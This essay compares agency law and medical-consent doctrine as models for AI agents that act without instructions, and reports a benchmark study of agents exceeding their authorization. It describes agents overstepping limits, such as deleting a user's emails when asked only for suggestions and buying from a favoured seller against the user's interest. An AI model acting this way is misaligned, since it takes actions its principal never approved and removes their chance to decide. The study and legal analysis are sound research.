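# Where agency law and medical consent fail as models for AI agents that act unasked

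## What implied authority and implied consent allow, and why they are applied to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal someone gave it, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. Its instructions cannot cover every situation, so eventually a task will fail unless the agent takes a step that nobody ordered or clearly forbade. Such a step is an initiative, and the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent takes it is the principal.

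The law already has rules for people who act for others without specific instructions. Agency law, the law of acting on someone else's behalf, lets an employee or a broker do some things that the person they act for, the principal, never spelled out. The law of medical consent lets a doctor treat some patients who never agreed. Both rest at least partly on a guess about what the absent person would have wanted, and the same guess is an obvious candidate for judging AI agents. This is the endorsement test: would the principal, fully informed, have approved the act if asked beforehand?

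Suppose an assistant at a small company must file a grant application by midnight. At 10 p.m., the assistant finds that the funder won't accept the application until a $400 fee is paid. The employer isn't answering the phone, but a company card is saved in the browser, and the assistant could pay with one click. Many employers would be annoyed the next morning if the assistant hadn't paid. Whether the assistant has the right to pay is a separate question, and the answer depends on which body of law one consults.

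### Authority that nobody spelled out

The standard account of American agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and its restatements are not statutes, but courts often cite them. Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which one person must put another's interests first. The relationship arises only when the principal "manifests assent" to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

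Between principal and agent, what the agent may do depends on actual authority. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from something the principal said or did that the principal wishes the act. Section 2.02 adds acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. This unspoken part of actual authority is called implied authority. The teaching site Open Casebook, which reproduces section 2.02, gives the example of a customer who asks a mechanic to repair a car's brakes. The customer does not also have to authorise the half-inch socket and the direction in which to turn it, but the request does not cover opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Most disputes concern acts between these two, such as ordering the brake parts.

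In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Deven Desai, who teaches business law at Georgia Tech, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist there, give the example of a boss who tells an assistant at three in the afternoon that a document urgently has to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends the document by FedEx for 150 dollars, although UPS would have cost 100 and the postal service 75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority, because the task was urgent, the boss gave no direction and FedEx is an ordinary choice. The assistant had to make a choice that a reasonable person with the same knowledge could believe the boss wanted, even if it was not the cheapest or the best.

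An express limit changes what implied authority allows. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of an agent who has a limit of 100 dollars but spends 150, and may then owe the difference.

To have authority, an agent must actually believe that the principal wants the act, and that belief must be reasonable. Both are judged by the agent's position when it acted. As Desai and Riedl point out, a principal who grants wide discretion must accept the result, even if they later regret it, provided that the agent acted reasonably. Authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it. Under section 3.09, it ends once circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent", so an instruction given in the morning can lapse by the evening.

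"Incidental" acts can include more than people may expect. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a federal appeal, Dye v. Tamko Building Products, about shingles that homeowners' roofers had ordered, opened and installed. The packages had contract terms printed on them. The court held the homeowners to those terms even though the roofers had opened the packages, because the roofers' authority to buy and use the shingles included authority to accept the terms.

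Apparent authority is a separate doctrine. It lets a third party hold the principal to an agent's unauthorised act if the principal's own words or conduct led the third party to reasonably believe the agent had authority.

The grant fee is a strong case for implied authority, because the objective is to file and the assistant can't file without paying the fee. If the employer said "get it in tonight" and the assistant has paid small fees with that card before, its authority is hard to dispute. Other facts would weaken the case. The office may require a signature for any purchase above 250 dollars. The employer may have saved the card in the browser for private shopping, not for the assistant's use. Or the employer may have written that afternoon to say that the grant no longer looked worth the trouble, which would make section 3.09 relevant. A flat ban on using the card would rule out implied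 authority, because section 8.09 obliges an agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions, and implied authority only fills gaps in those instructions. Paying despite the ban would be an out-of-authorization action, meaning one beyond the scope the principal granted, even if the company won the grant. The employer could still approve the payment afterward, which lawyers call ratification.

### When nobody can reach the owner

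Implied authority starts from something the principal said or did. English courts also developed agency of necessity, a doctrine for cases where nothing the principal had said covered the situation. Vollans, in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, traces it to ships' masters in foreign ports who needed money for the voyage and could not get instructions from home in time. The doctrine let the master sell cargo or pledge the ship and bind the owner to the bargain. Vollans notes that other jurisdictions met the same need by extending implied authority in an emergency.

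English judges allow only a narrow exception to the rule that a person who saves someone else's property unasked cannot charge the owner for it. Lord Justice Bowen wrote in 1886 that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". In the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), a dispute over an oil tanker, Lord Sumption took the earlier cases on the exception to require an emergency, steps taken solely for the benefit of the goods, and circumstances that made it impossible to communicate with their owner.

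The decision in Springer v. Great Western Railway, listed under delay to perishable goods in Lloyd's Law Reports' *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (1920), depended on whether the railway could have contacted the owner of the goods. The railway had agreed to carry tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London, by ship to Weymouth and then by train. According to LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law*, a student essay that collects the cases, bad weather held the ship back for three days, and a strike then slowed the unloading. Some of the tomatoes were going bad, and the railway sold the load locally. The Court of Appeal held the railway liable to the owner because it could have asked him what he wanted done and had not tried.

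Being unable to reach an owner does not by itself give an agent authority to act. In Prager v. Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock (1924), merchants sold furs they were holding for an owner whom war had cut off from contact. They lost in court because the furs would not spoil and were gaining value, and the judge did not accept that the merchants had acted in good faith.

Textbooks often illustrate the doctrine with *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874). A horse arrived by rail at Sandy station late at night, and the railway put it in a livery stable. Its owner, Mr Swaffield, did not collect it the next morning and refused to give any instructions unless the railway paid the whole cost of keeping and delivering it. After four months the railway took the horse to his farm, sued him for the stabling, and won. Chief Baron Kelly observed that the only alternative had been to leave the horse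 at the station or on the high road, where it would have been a danger to itself and to other people.

The case is a poor illustration, though, because the railway and the owner were in touch throughout. Lord Sumption said of it in 2012 that "there was no emergency and no agency". On his reading, the railway recovered its money because it still had the horse when the contract of carriage ended. It therefore still had a duty to look after the animal, and a person with such a duty may charge the owner for the cost of performing it. The UK Supreme Court took this reasoning from The Winson, a 1982 House of Lords decision about salvors who had taken wheat from a stranded ship and stored it in Manila. The wheat's owners could be reached but did not answer. Lord Diplock separated two claims that earlier judges had treated as one. A helper who wants to commit the owner to a contract with a third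 party must show that it was impossible to ask the owner. If the helper already has charge of the goods and only wants expenses back, it is enough that the owner gave no instructions.

Under Lord Diplock's distinction, the stricter rule applies to the assistant because paying with the company card spends the employer's money with an outsider. One unanswered call at ten in the evening is weak evidence that contact was impossible. The assistant should at least have sent a message, tried another number and asked a colleague. Even then, an English court might well decide that the doctrine did not apply, because it developed from cases about ships that could not sail and cargo that would rot, which are unlike a lost chance of a grant. Vollans, writing about the age of mobile phones and email, concludes that the strict test of necessity is the main limit on the doctrine, more than the ease of getting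 in touch.

The assistant could also pay with a personal card and ask for the money back. If the assistant had implied authority to pay the fee, the employer has to reimburse it. If not, the assistant's position is close to that of Bowen's uninvited helper. Swaffield is at best an analogy, because it concerned a horse in the claimant's care rather than an unfinished application.

### Treating a patient who has not agreed

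The default is stricter in medicine because treatment involves the patient's body. A doctor who touches a patient without consent commits battery, a civil wrong, even if the doctor meant no harm and the result was not bad.

The leading American illustration is Mohr v. Williams, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1905. Mrs Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, Dr Williams could examine her left ear properly for the first time. He found it in a worse state than the right, with dead bone in the inner wall of the middle ear, and operated on it instead. She sued, and the jury gave her 14,322.50 dollars. The trial judge set that sum aside as excessive, and the Supreme Court affirmed his orders. But the court agreed with Mrs Mohr that an operation without consent is a battery unless the circumstances excuse the lack of consent. Her family doctor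 was in the room and agreed with the change of plan, but the court did not accept his agreement as a substitute for hers.

The same opinion set out when a doctor may treat a patient without express consent. If someone is unconscious and needs prompt treatment to save life or limb, the law implies consent. If a surgeon in the middle of an agreed operation finds something unexpected that would endanger the patient's life or health, the surgeon may treat that too. The modern emergency exception applies when a patient cannot decide, delay is dangerous and nobody knows of a refusal. "Implied consent" refers both to this legal presumption and to consent shown by conduct, as when a patient rolls up a sleeve for an injection.

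Half a century later, the Supreme Court of North Carolina gave surgeons more discretion in Kennedy v. Parrott (1956). A surgeon removing a patient's appendix found enlarged cysts on her left ovary and punctured them. She developed phlebitis, an inflammation of the veins, in her leg and sued. The court ruled for the surgeon. It reasoned that the old strict rule dated from when surgeons operated in the patient's home, usually with the patient awake and family close by, so there was always someone to ask. When a patient was under anaesthetic in a hospital and nobody was at hand to consent for her, the court would treat consent to a major internal operation as general. The surgeon could then extend the operation to a diseased condition in the area of the original incision if sound professional judgment called for it, unless the patient had ruled that out in advance.

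In Marshall v. Curry (1933), a surgeon in Nova Scotia, Canada, was repairing a hernia when he found that the patient's left testicle was badly diseased, and he removed it. The court accepted that this was necessary to protect the patient's health and possibly his life, and dismissed the claim. Chief Justice Chisholm thought it more honest to leave consent out and say that the surgeon has a duty to act in such an emergency.

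In Murray v. McMurchy (1949), a doctor in British Columbia found fibroid tumours in the wall of a patient's uterus during a Caesarean section. He tied her tubes to spare her the hazards of another pregnancy. The court ruled against him because the tumours were no immediate danger and it would not have been unreasonable to wait until she woke and could decide. Tying her tubes during the Caesarean was convenient, since her abdomen was already open, but it was not necessary.

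The distinction applies fairly well to the grant. If the deadline is final and the company has no second chance, paying the fee resembles the surgery in Marshall. If the funder runs another round next month with the same money on offer, paying tonight is closer to Murray, and the assistant can wait for an answer. The limits on where a surgeon may operate also carry over. If the assistant spots a wrong total in the budget table and corrects it, it is working within the original incision, as the surgeon did in Kennedy. If it notices that the company's web domain expires in three weeks and renews it on the same card, it is acting outside the task it was given, like the surgeon who operated on Mrs Mohr's left ear, even though the purchase may be sensible and perhaps more important than the grant.

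Medical law is too strict a model for small sums, however, because a bank can often return 400 dollars, while the removal of a testicle is permanent. Employers also routinely expect staff to do convenient things without asking. The distinction between necessary and convenient acts becomes more useful as the act gets harder to undo.

### How far the endorsement test matches the law

Implied authority comes closest to the endorsement test. Section 3.09, which covers a principal who would no longer assent, is nearly the same test in negative form. The words "fully informed" also have a counterpart in section 8.06, under which a principal's consent excuses an agent's disloyal act only if the agent disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly.

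Actual authority and the endorsement test can still give different answers, because the first depends on the agent's evidence and the second on the principal's answer. If the employer decided over dinner to drop the grant and told nobody, the assistant still had authority to pay the fee, since it had no way of knowing about the decision. The payment fails the endorsement test, though, because the employer would have refused it. If the assistant instead books a cheap training day it sees on the funder's website, and the employer would have loved the idea, the booking passes the endorsement test. But the assistant had no authority to make it, because nothing the employer had said or done pointed to it and the application did not need it.

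Unlike the endorsement test as stated, agency of necessity also requires the agent to ask first when there is time. The owner of the tomatoes might well have agreed to a sale at Weymouth, but the railway lost because it had not asked him. Similarly, the surgeon in Mohr could have let the patient wake up and asked her. In both cases, the court did not accept a plausible guess when there was time to ask. Anyone who uses the endorsement test for AI agents should add this condition, because otherwise the test would let an agent guess when it could have sent a message.

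The emergency exception rests on a presumption about what patients in general want, which a known refusal defeats. Chief Justice Chisholm would have removed even this reference to the patient's will. The endorsement test, by contrast, depends on what one particular principal would endorse, and that principal may have unusual preferences. An employer is entitled to prefer losing a grant to having anyone use the card, but a presumption about reasonable employers would get that preference wrong.

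### From the assistant to an AI agent

On a strict reading, agency law does not apply to AI agents. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary. This follows from the definition in section 1.01, which requires two persons and the agent's own agreement. Desai and Riedl accept this, writing that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human and that agency law therefore provides no basis for the relationship between the two.

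Riedl and Desai still borrow from agency law because nobody can write complete instructions for work in the open world, whether for a person or a program. Computer scientists call this an incomplete objective, and value alignment is their name for the effort to make a system act in line with its users' values despite the gaps. Riedl and Desai pair value alignment with implied authority. In their account, a language model fills the gaps by drawing on its training, where a human assistant would draw on experience with the employer. Developers first train the model to predict text, then tune it on examples of preferred responses, and finally score its outputs and adjust it towards those that human raters or another model judged better. This training makes the model better at following instructions, and so better at inferring what a request left out.

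The inference can go wrong even in everyday purchases. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that paid $31.43, including fees, for a dozen eggs. An instruction to buy eggs plausibly implies "at the best price", but just after a bird flu outbreak, the agent still can't infer from that whether to pay a high price or return without eggs. They also find that the usual aims of alignment training (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) leave out loyalty. For example, a user might want an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, but a human agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty.

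Desai and Riedl use agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look to engineering for the means, rather than proposing to treat software as staff. They expect software to report to its principal more reliably than people do, because a developer can require a program to report and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a human agent can keep quiet. Their confidence is better justified for controls outside the model, such as the interface a purchase has to pass through, than for the model's own restraint. Their article quotes a warning from an OpenAI paper that hard-coded restrictions may lose their effect as agents become more sophisticated.

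Suppose an AI agent is doing the assistant's job. It is ten in the evening, the fee is unpaid, the employer has not replied to two messages, and the browser will fill in the card number. The endorsement test gives the same answer as before, because an employer who would have told the assistant to pay would presumably have told the software to pay. But several other circumstances have changed.

The assistant's guess came from months of working for this employer, while the software's comes from its training, its instructions and whatever files it can open. The assistant might have to repay the 400 dollars or might lose the job, and a surgeon who oversteps can lose a licence. The software has no money, job or licence to lose, and it cannot pay on its own card and claim the money back. Implied authority also depends on what the agent actually believed, and agency of necessity on good faith. Courts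 have long practice in inferring belief and good faith from a person's testimony and conduct, but much less in inferring them from a model.

Many companies may also be running copies of the same assistant, with the same weights (the numbers that training fixed in the model) and similar instructions. If the assistant misreads this kind of situation, it may do so at all of them on the same night, which is a correlated error. And every judgment described so far was an after-the-fact review, made once the tomatoes had been sold or the ear had been cut. For an AI agent, the principal or the developer could instead require an advance review, a check that the payment must pass before it goes out.

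## Predicting what the principal would have approved

The software that finds the grant fee unpaid has to predict what the employer would say. Relatives of incapacitated patients face a similar task under the substituted judgment standard, which requires them to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article on extending the idea to children, splits the standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that other people should act on the answer. An AI agent could predict its principal perfectly and still need an argument for acting on the prediction. In medicine, that argument depends on facts about the patient that are seldom true of an employer.

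### The patient's situation and the employer's

The emergency exception assumes that the patient cannot decide, but an employer who is asleep can decide in the morning. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can check a guess about what an incapacitated patient would want. There may be no record of the patient's view, nobody can ask, and a patient who goes untreated may die. Even a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness and give a different answer than they would have given before. Doctors and relatives guess because they will never have the answer. An employer will usually give one within hours, so an AI agent that guesses mostly just avoids the wait.

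Waiting is dangerous for a bleeding patient but seldom dangerous in an office. The grant is unusual because it has a midnight deadline, and even there waiting risks only the employer's money. An agent that asks at every step is not much use, but that is an inconvenience, and inconvenience did not excuse the doctor in Murray v. McMurchy.

The exception also requires that nobody knows of a refusal. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write an advance directive, a document that says which treatments they would accept. Even when patients had stated their preferences, the orders in their medical records agreed with them only 30.2% of the time in one study cited by the review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*.

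An employer leaves many more records, including emails, account settings, spending rules and earlier conversations with the software. A refusal is therefore more likely to exist somewhere, and if the agent hasn't seen one, that is weaker evidence that none exists. The ban on using the card might be in a message from March that the agent could have opened but didn't. Or the agent might have read the message and lost track of it, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If "no known refusal" is to excuse an AI agent, someone has to specify how thoroughly it must search for one.

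Of the conditions that make a doctor's guess safe, the patient's wish to survive matters most. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* shows how accurate a guess can be when nearly everyone wants the same thing. Researchers asked 200 patients whether they would want tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, if they had a stroke, and asked someone close to each patient to predict the answer. The predictions were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who assumed that everyone did would have been right 97.5% of the time. The people close to the five patients who would have refused predicted only one of those refusals.

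The same study reports kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.18 for the drug and -0.02 for whether to join a certain kind of clinical trial, a question on which patients were more divided. People close to the patient guessed well when nearly everyone wanted the same thing, but knowing the individual seems to have helped very little.

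The review of very old patients reports that most seriously ill people would decline treatment if they would survive with severe mental or physical impairment. Emergency doctors rarely have time to find out whether a particular patient would. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), a notice from the Technical University of Munich about a radio interview, gives the usual order of sources, with a living will first and then relatives' account of what the patient would presumably want. In an acute emergency with neither, doctors act in the patient's best interests. They can do so without knowing the patient because almost any patient would agree.

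An AI agent can do some things that hardly anyone would object to, such as saving an open document before the computer shuts down. But people differ on most choices about money, messages and files. One manager deletes every newsletter unread, while another keeps them all because suppliers announce price changes in them. Some employers would pay 400 dollars for a small chance of a grant, and others would want to see the odds first.

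### Custom and past dealings

Implied authority does not require incapacity or danger, so it is a better model for a principal who can answer. It does require evidence of what this principal wants, usually trade custom (what people in that line of work normally do) and past dealings between the two sides. The assistant who sent the urgent document by FedEx relied on custom, while the one who had paid small fees with the company card before could rely on past dealings.

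AI agents have little established custom to help them predict what a principal would approve. Offices have sent parcels by courier for decades, so a boss who asks for urgent delivery knows roughly what an assistant will do. Far fewer employers have a settled expectation of what software may do with a card number saved in a browser. Some will regard the saved number as permission to use it, while others will be shocked that the software did. A model can learn from its training text how human assistants behave, but an employer may not have meant to give software the same latitude.

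Past dealings should be easier, since an AI agent can keep notes on every earlier conversation, but those notes can also mislead it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the pressures that push AI agents past their instructions into 14 kinds, several of which involve outdated past dealings. In one kind, an old instruction in the agent's memory still seems to apply, although the agent could find a fact showing that the situation has changed. In another, the agent relies on information from a different session without checking the present one.

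Suppose the employer wrote "pay any filing fee under 500 dollars, don't ask me" in April, during a busy month of applications. In October the instruction is still in the agent's memory, and its wording covers the 400-dollar grant fee. A human assistant who had been there in April would probably remember why the employer wrote it. Section 3.09 of the *Restatement* gives the right result in principle, but the agent can realise that the employer would no longer assent only if its notes also record the reason for the instruction.

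### How well relatives guess

A husband or daughter has usually known the patient for years, so their accuracy in predicting the patient's choices gives some idea of how hard it is to predict what a principal would have approved. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. The researchers separately asked each patient's surrogate, the person who would decide in the patient's place, to predict the answers. One scenario, quoted in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), concerns a patient who has been in a coma for months after a stroke, needs a machine to breathe and will probably not wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient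 if the heart stops.

In 16 studies covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer 68% of the time, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time.

Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin whom the law would appoint by default, and those who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not. In several studies, doctors did worse than surrogates. The authors suspect that even 68% may be too high for real cases, because surrogates in a hospital must understand the medical facts while frightened and grieving.

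Later work has found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 papers, most of which measured how well surrogates predicted a patient's wishes. The median accuracy was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. The lowest and highest results, 33% and 100%, both came from a single experiment with 14 pairs. Surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia were all correct, while only a third of those who heard a verbal description were.

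The evidence on discussing preferences is more mixed in Clayton and colleagues' review than in the earlier one. Two studies found that surrogates who had talked with the patient predicted more accurately. A much larger study of 2,750 couples or other pairs found that such talks made surrogates less uncertain but did not reduce their errors. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, describes the same pattern in earlier research, with surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know after a conversation. This is worrying for anyone who wants to rely on an agent's confidence, because past dealings may raise confidence more than accuracy.

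Surrogates may never be able to predict patients' wishes perfectly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so a surrogate who knew what a patient wanted last year can be wrong about what they want now. In everyday life, too, people choosing for others often pick something the other person would not have picked, according to the review *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision Making*. It considers whether they start from how they would decide for themselves and fail to adjust properly.

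### Software that predicts a patient's wishes

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler followed their review by testing whether a simple rule could predict patients' wishes as well as relatives did. Polls suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it might return them to a state in which they can reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In one survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The researchers turned these findings into a rule, which predicted that a patient would want treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it.

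The rule used no information about any individual patient. When applied to the scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough detail, it was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier and involved familiar things such as comas and resuscitation.

The result led to proposals for a better predictor. Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a formal version, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Researchers would survey many people about their background, attitudes, experiences and treatment choices, and a statistical model would estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first machine-learning proof of concept,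 which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Earp and colleagues report that its accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as relatives.

Critics objected to these predictors' use of demographic data. Suppose 90% of people with a patient's age, education and religion would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced dementia. A predictor would recommend refusal for all of them, including the 10% who would want antibiotics. Even when the recommendation is right, it rests on what similar people want and ignores the patient's own reasons. Critics argued that it may therefore match the patient's wishes without respecting their autonomy.

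Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing a version built on a large language model, called the P4. Developers would fine-tune the model (train it further) on material from or about the patient, such as emails, health records, interviews, questionnaires and social media posts. The P4 remains a proposal, and the researchers were still working on a prototype in 2026. They are encouraged by a study in which a model personalised with interview data predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their answers two weeks later.

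The technical objection that matters most for AI agents comes from Starke and Jox, who warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the view most common in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues reply that the balance between general and personal data depends on how developers do the fine-tuning, and that only tests can show how well it works. That is a fair reply for personally fine-tuned models, but an ordinary office agent, which many customers share, usually has no personal fine-tuning, so it is more likely to do what a typical employer would want instead of what its own employer wants.

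Other critics doubted that a language model could understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather wants treatment even if nobody knows why. The P4 could also cite evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live on unable to communicate, and leave a person to judge how strong that evidence is. To protect private correspondence, they suggest that people consent in advance and that hospitals run the model on their own computers. Because people often present a flattering version of themselves on social media, they would use other sources too, and they add that people also write advance directives with an audience in mind.

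Some critics think a predictor should be clearly more accurate than relatives before anyone uses it to settle disputes or question a relative's judgment. Earp and colleagues think that a predictor only as accurate as relatives could help patients who have no relatives, and might ease the burden on relatives who dread deciding alone. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises an objection that better accuracy alone would not answer. If good evidence of the patient's wishes exists, people can consult it directly, and if it doesn't, the model has nothing personal to learn from. This objection doesn't seem decisive to me for patients with thirty years of scattered correspondence, because a model could search it faster than a family could.

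Most of these replies compare the P4 with current practice, in which nobody can ask the patient and relatives are often wrong. That comparison favours almost any decent predictor, but it doesn't apply to an employer who can answer a message, because asking will nearly always work better than predicting the answer. Earp and colleagues also want the P4 to inform a person who then decides, whereas an AI agent that pays the fee both makes the prediction and acts on it. Ballantyne and Style, responding to the proposal, suggested the use that would suit an employer best, in which the P4 drafts an advance directive while the person can still read it, and the person corrects and approves the draft.

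### How often AI agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues open their paper with a case. Emily asks an AI agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. She checks at once and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions.

Emily might well have approved each deletion if the agent had asked, so the endorsement test may excuse the agent. The deletions more clearly fall outside its implied authority. She asked for suggestions, which the agent could list without deleting anything, so the deletions were neither necessary nor incidental to the task. She presumably also wanted to decide for herself, and the agent prevented that even if it guessed correctly about every email.

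To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 real cases in which an AI agent had exceeded a user's instructions, drawn from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research. For each case they wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the user's authorization. They turned the cases into 44 simulated tasks, then created another 242 by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286.

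The researchers ran every task with four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They tested each model at low and high reasoning effort, which sets how much it reasons before acting. They also ran each one in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. That made 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Another language model played the principal, who replied only when the agent made contact and refused anything outside the original request. A separate model judged the runs. A human checked 100 of them and agreed with it in 97 on whether the agent had overstepped.

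The agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's harness. Among runs in which the agent completed the task, the rate was 19.1%, almost the same as the overall rate. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with each agent, 24.3% of agent-task pairs had at least one unauthorized action.

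Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That estimate is too strong for ordinary office work, because they started from cases that had gone wrong and built a source of pressure into every task. But the judge checked only for actions on a list written in advance, so it missed any other oversteps.

More reasoning did not help overall: the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, going from 16.2% to 19.6%. One possible explanation is that the agents had too little evidence about the principal, which more reasoning cannot supply, but the benchmark does not test this.

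The stakes made little difference either. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a gap that could be chance. They overstepped more often under everyday pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut (23.5%), than when someone had planted malicious instructions in the material they read (17.6%). So a developer cannot solve the problem just by defending agents against attackers.

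Agents consulted the principal before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the type of task, but it is an association, because nobody randomly assigned agents to ask. An agent may be more likely to ask when the limit of its authority is easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real principals are needed before anyone treats asking as the cause.

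Another reason for caution is that in 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the principal, it asked nothing until after its first overstep. The simulated principal also answered every time, whereas a real one may be asleep, change their mind or approve a request without reading it properly.

### Relatives and AI agents side by side

Relatives were wrong in about 32% of their predictions, and AI agents overstepped in 19.2% of their runs. These rates don't show that AI agents know their principals better than relatives know patients, because they measure different errors. The surrogate studies count errors in both directions, including treatments that a patient wanted and the relative thought they would refuse. AuthorizationBench counts only acts that went too far, so it doesn't count cases where an agent held back from something its principal would have welcomed.

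The two figures also measure different things. The relatives had to predict an answer, which researchers compared with what a real patient had said. The AI agents had to do a job, and nobody asked them what the principal wanted. The overall rate does not show whether an agent overstepped because it guessed wrong, because it never considered what the principal wanted, or because it recognised the limit and went ahead.

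The relatives were standing in for someone who, in the scenario, could not answer, whereas the AI agents could contact the principal at any time. The researchers also made sure that an agent could complete every task without overstepping. None of the 286 tasks therefore matches the hardest version of the grant case, in which the application fails unless the agent pays and the employer does not reply.

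In both sets of findings, a plausible remedy disappointed. Talking to the patient beforehand did not reliably make relatives more accurate, and more reasoning did not reliably keep AI agents within their instructions. Anyone who wants to let an AI agent act on a guess should therefore ask for its record with that kind of principal and decision, rather than infer a good one from how much the agent has read or how long it thinks.

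The method from the surrogate studies would produce such a record. Researchers could ask real employers which of fifty possible initiatives they would approve, then have a human colleague and an AI agent each predict the answers. They could then compare the agent's accuracy with the colleague's, and count both the welcome initiatives the agent expected employers to reject and the unwelcome ones it expected them to approve.

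## Personal liability and the professional licence

An assistant who pays the grant fee on a guess risks 400 dollars and perhaps a job, and a surgeon who exceeds a patient's consent risks a licence. On one influential view, principals can safely let other people act on a guess only because those people have something to lose. An AI agent has nothing to lose, so if that view is right, agency law applied to software lacks the personal risk that keeps human agents within their authority.

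### What a human agent can lose

Section 8.09 of the *Restatement* obliges an agent to follow lawful instructions and to act only within actual authority. An agent who exceeds that authority and causes a loss owes the principal compensation. Riedl and Desai's example of the agent who spent 150 dollars against a limit of 100 is such a case. A reasonable mistake about what the principal wanted is not a breach, because in that case the agent had actual authority.

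The other party to the deal may also have a claim. Under section 6.10, a person who makes a contract in someone else's name gives an implied warranty of authority, a promise that they have the power to bind that other person. Suppose the assistant signs the company up for a year of grant-writing software at 6,000 dollars without the employer's permission, and the employer refuses to pay. If the company isn't bound through apparent authority, the supplier can sue the assistant and claim the profit it expected, without having to prove that the assistant was careless or dishonest. The assistant is not liable if the employer ratifies the contract, if the assistant had told the supplier not to assume any authority, or if the supplier already knew there was none.

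Agents are also personally liable for their own torts, meaning civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a machine learning conference in 2026, points out that this is true even when the agent acted within its authority. An employee who lies to a buyer on the boss's orders can be sued along with the boss.

A doctor can be sued for negligent treatment or for battery, as Mrs Mohr's doctor was over her left ear. Malpractice insurance normally pays the damages, but it can't replace a licence, which a state medical board can restrict, suspend or revoke. A doctor without a licence cannot practise, so for most doctors the licence is worth far more than anything they would personally pay after a lawsuit.

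### How later liability replaces supervision

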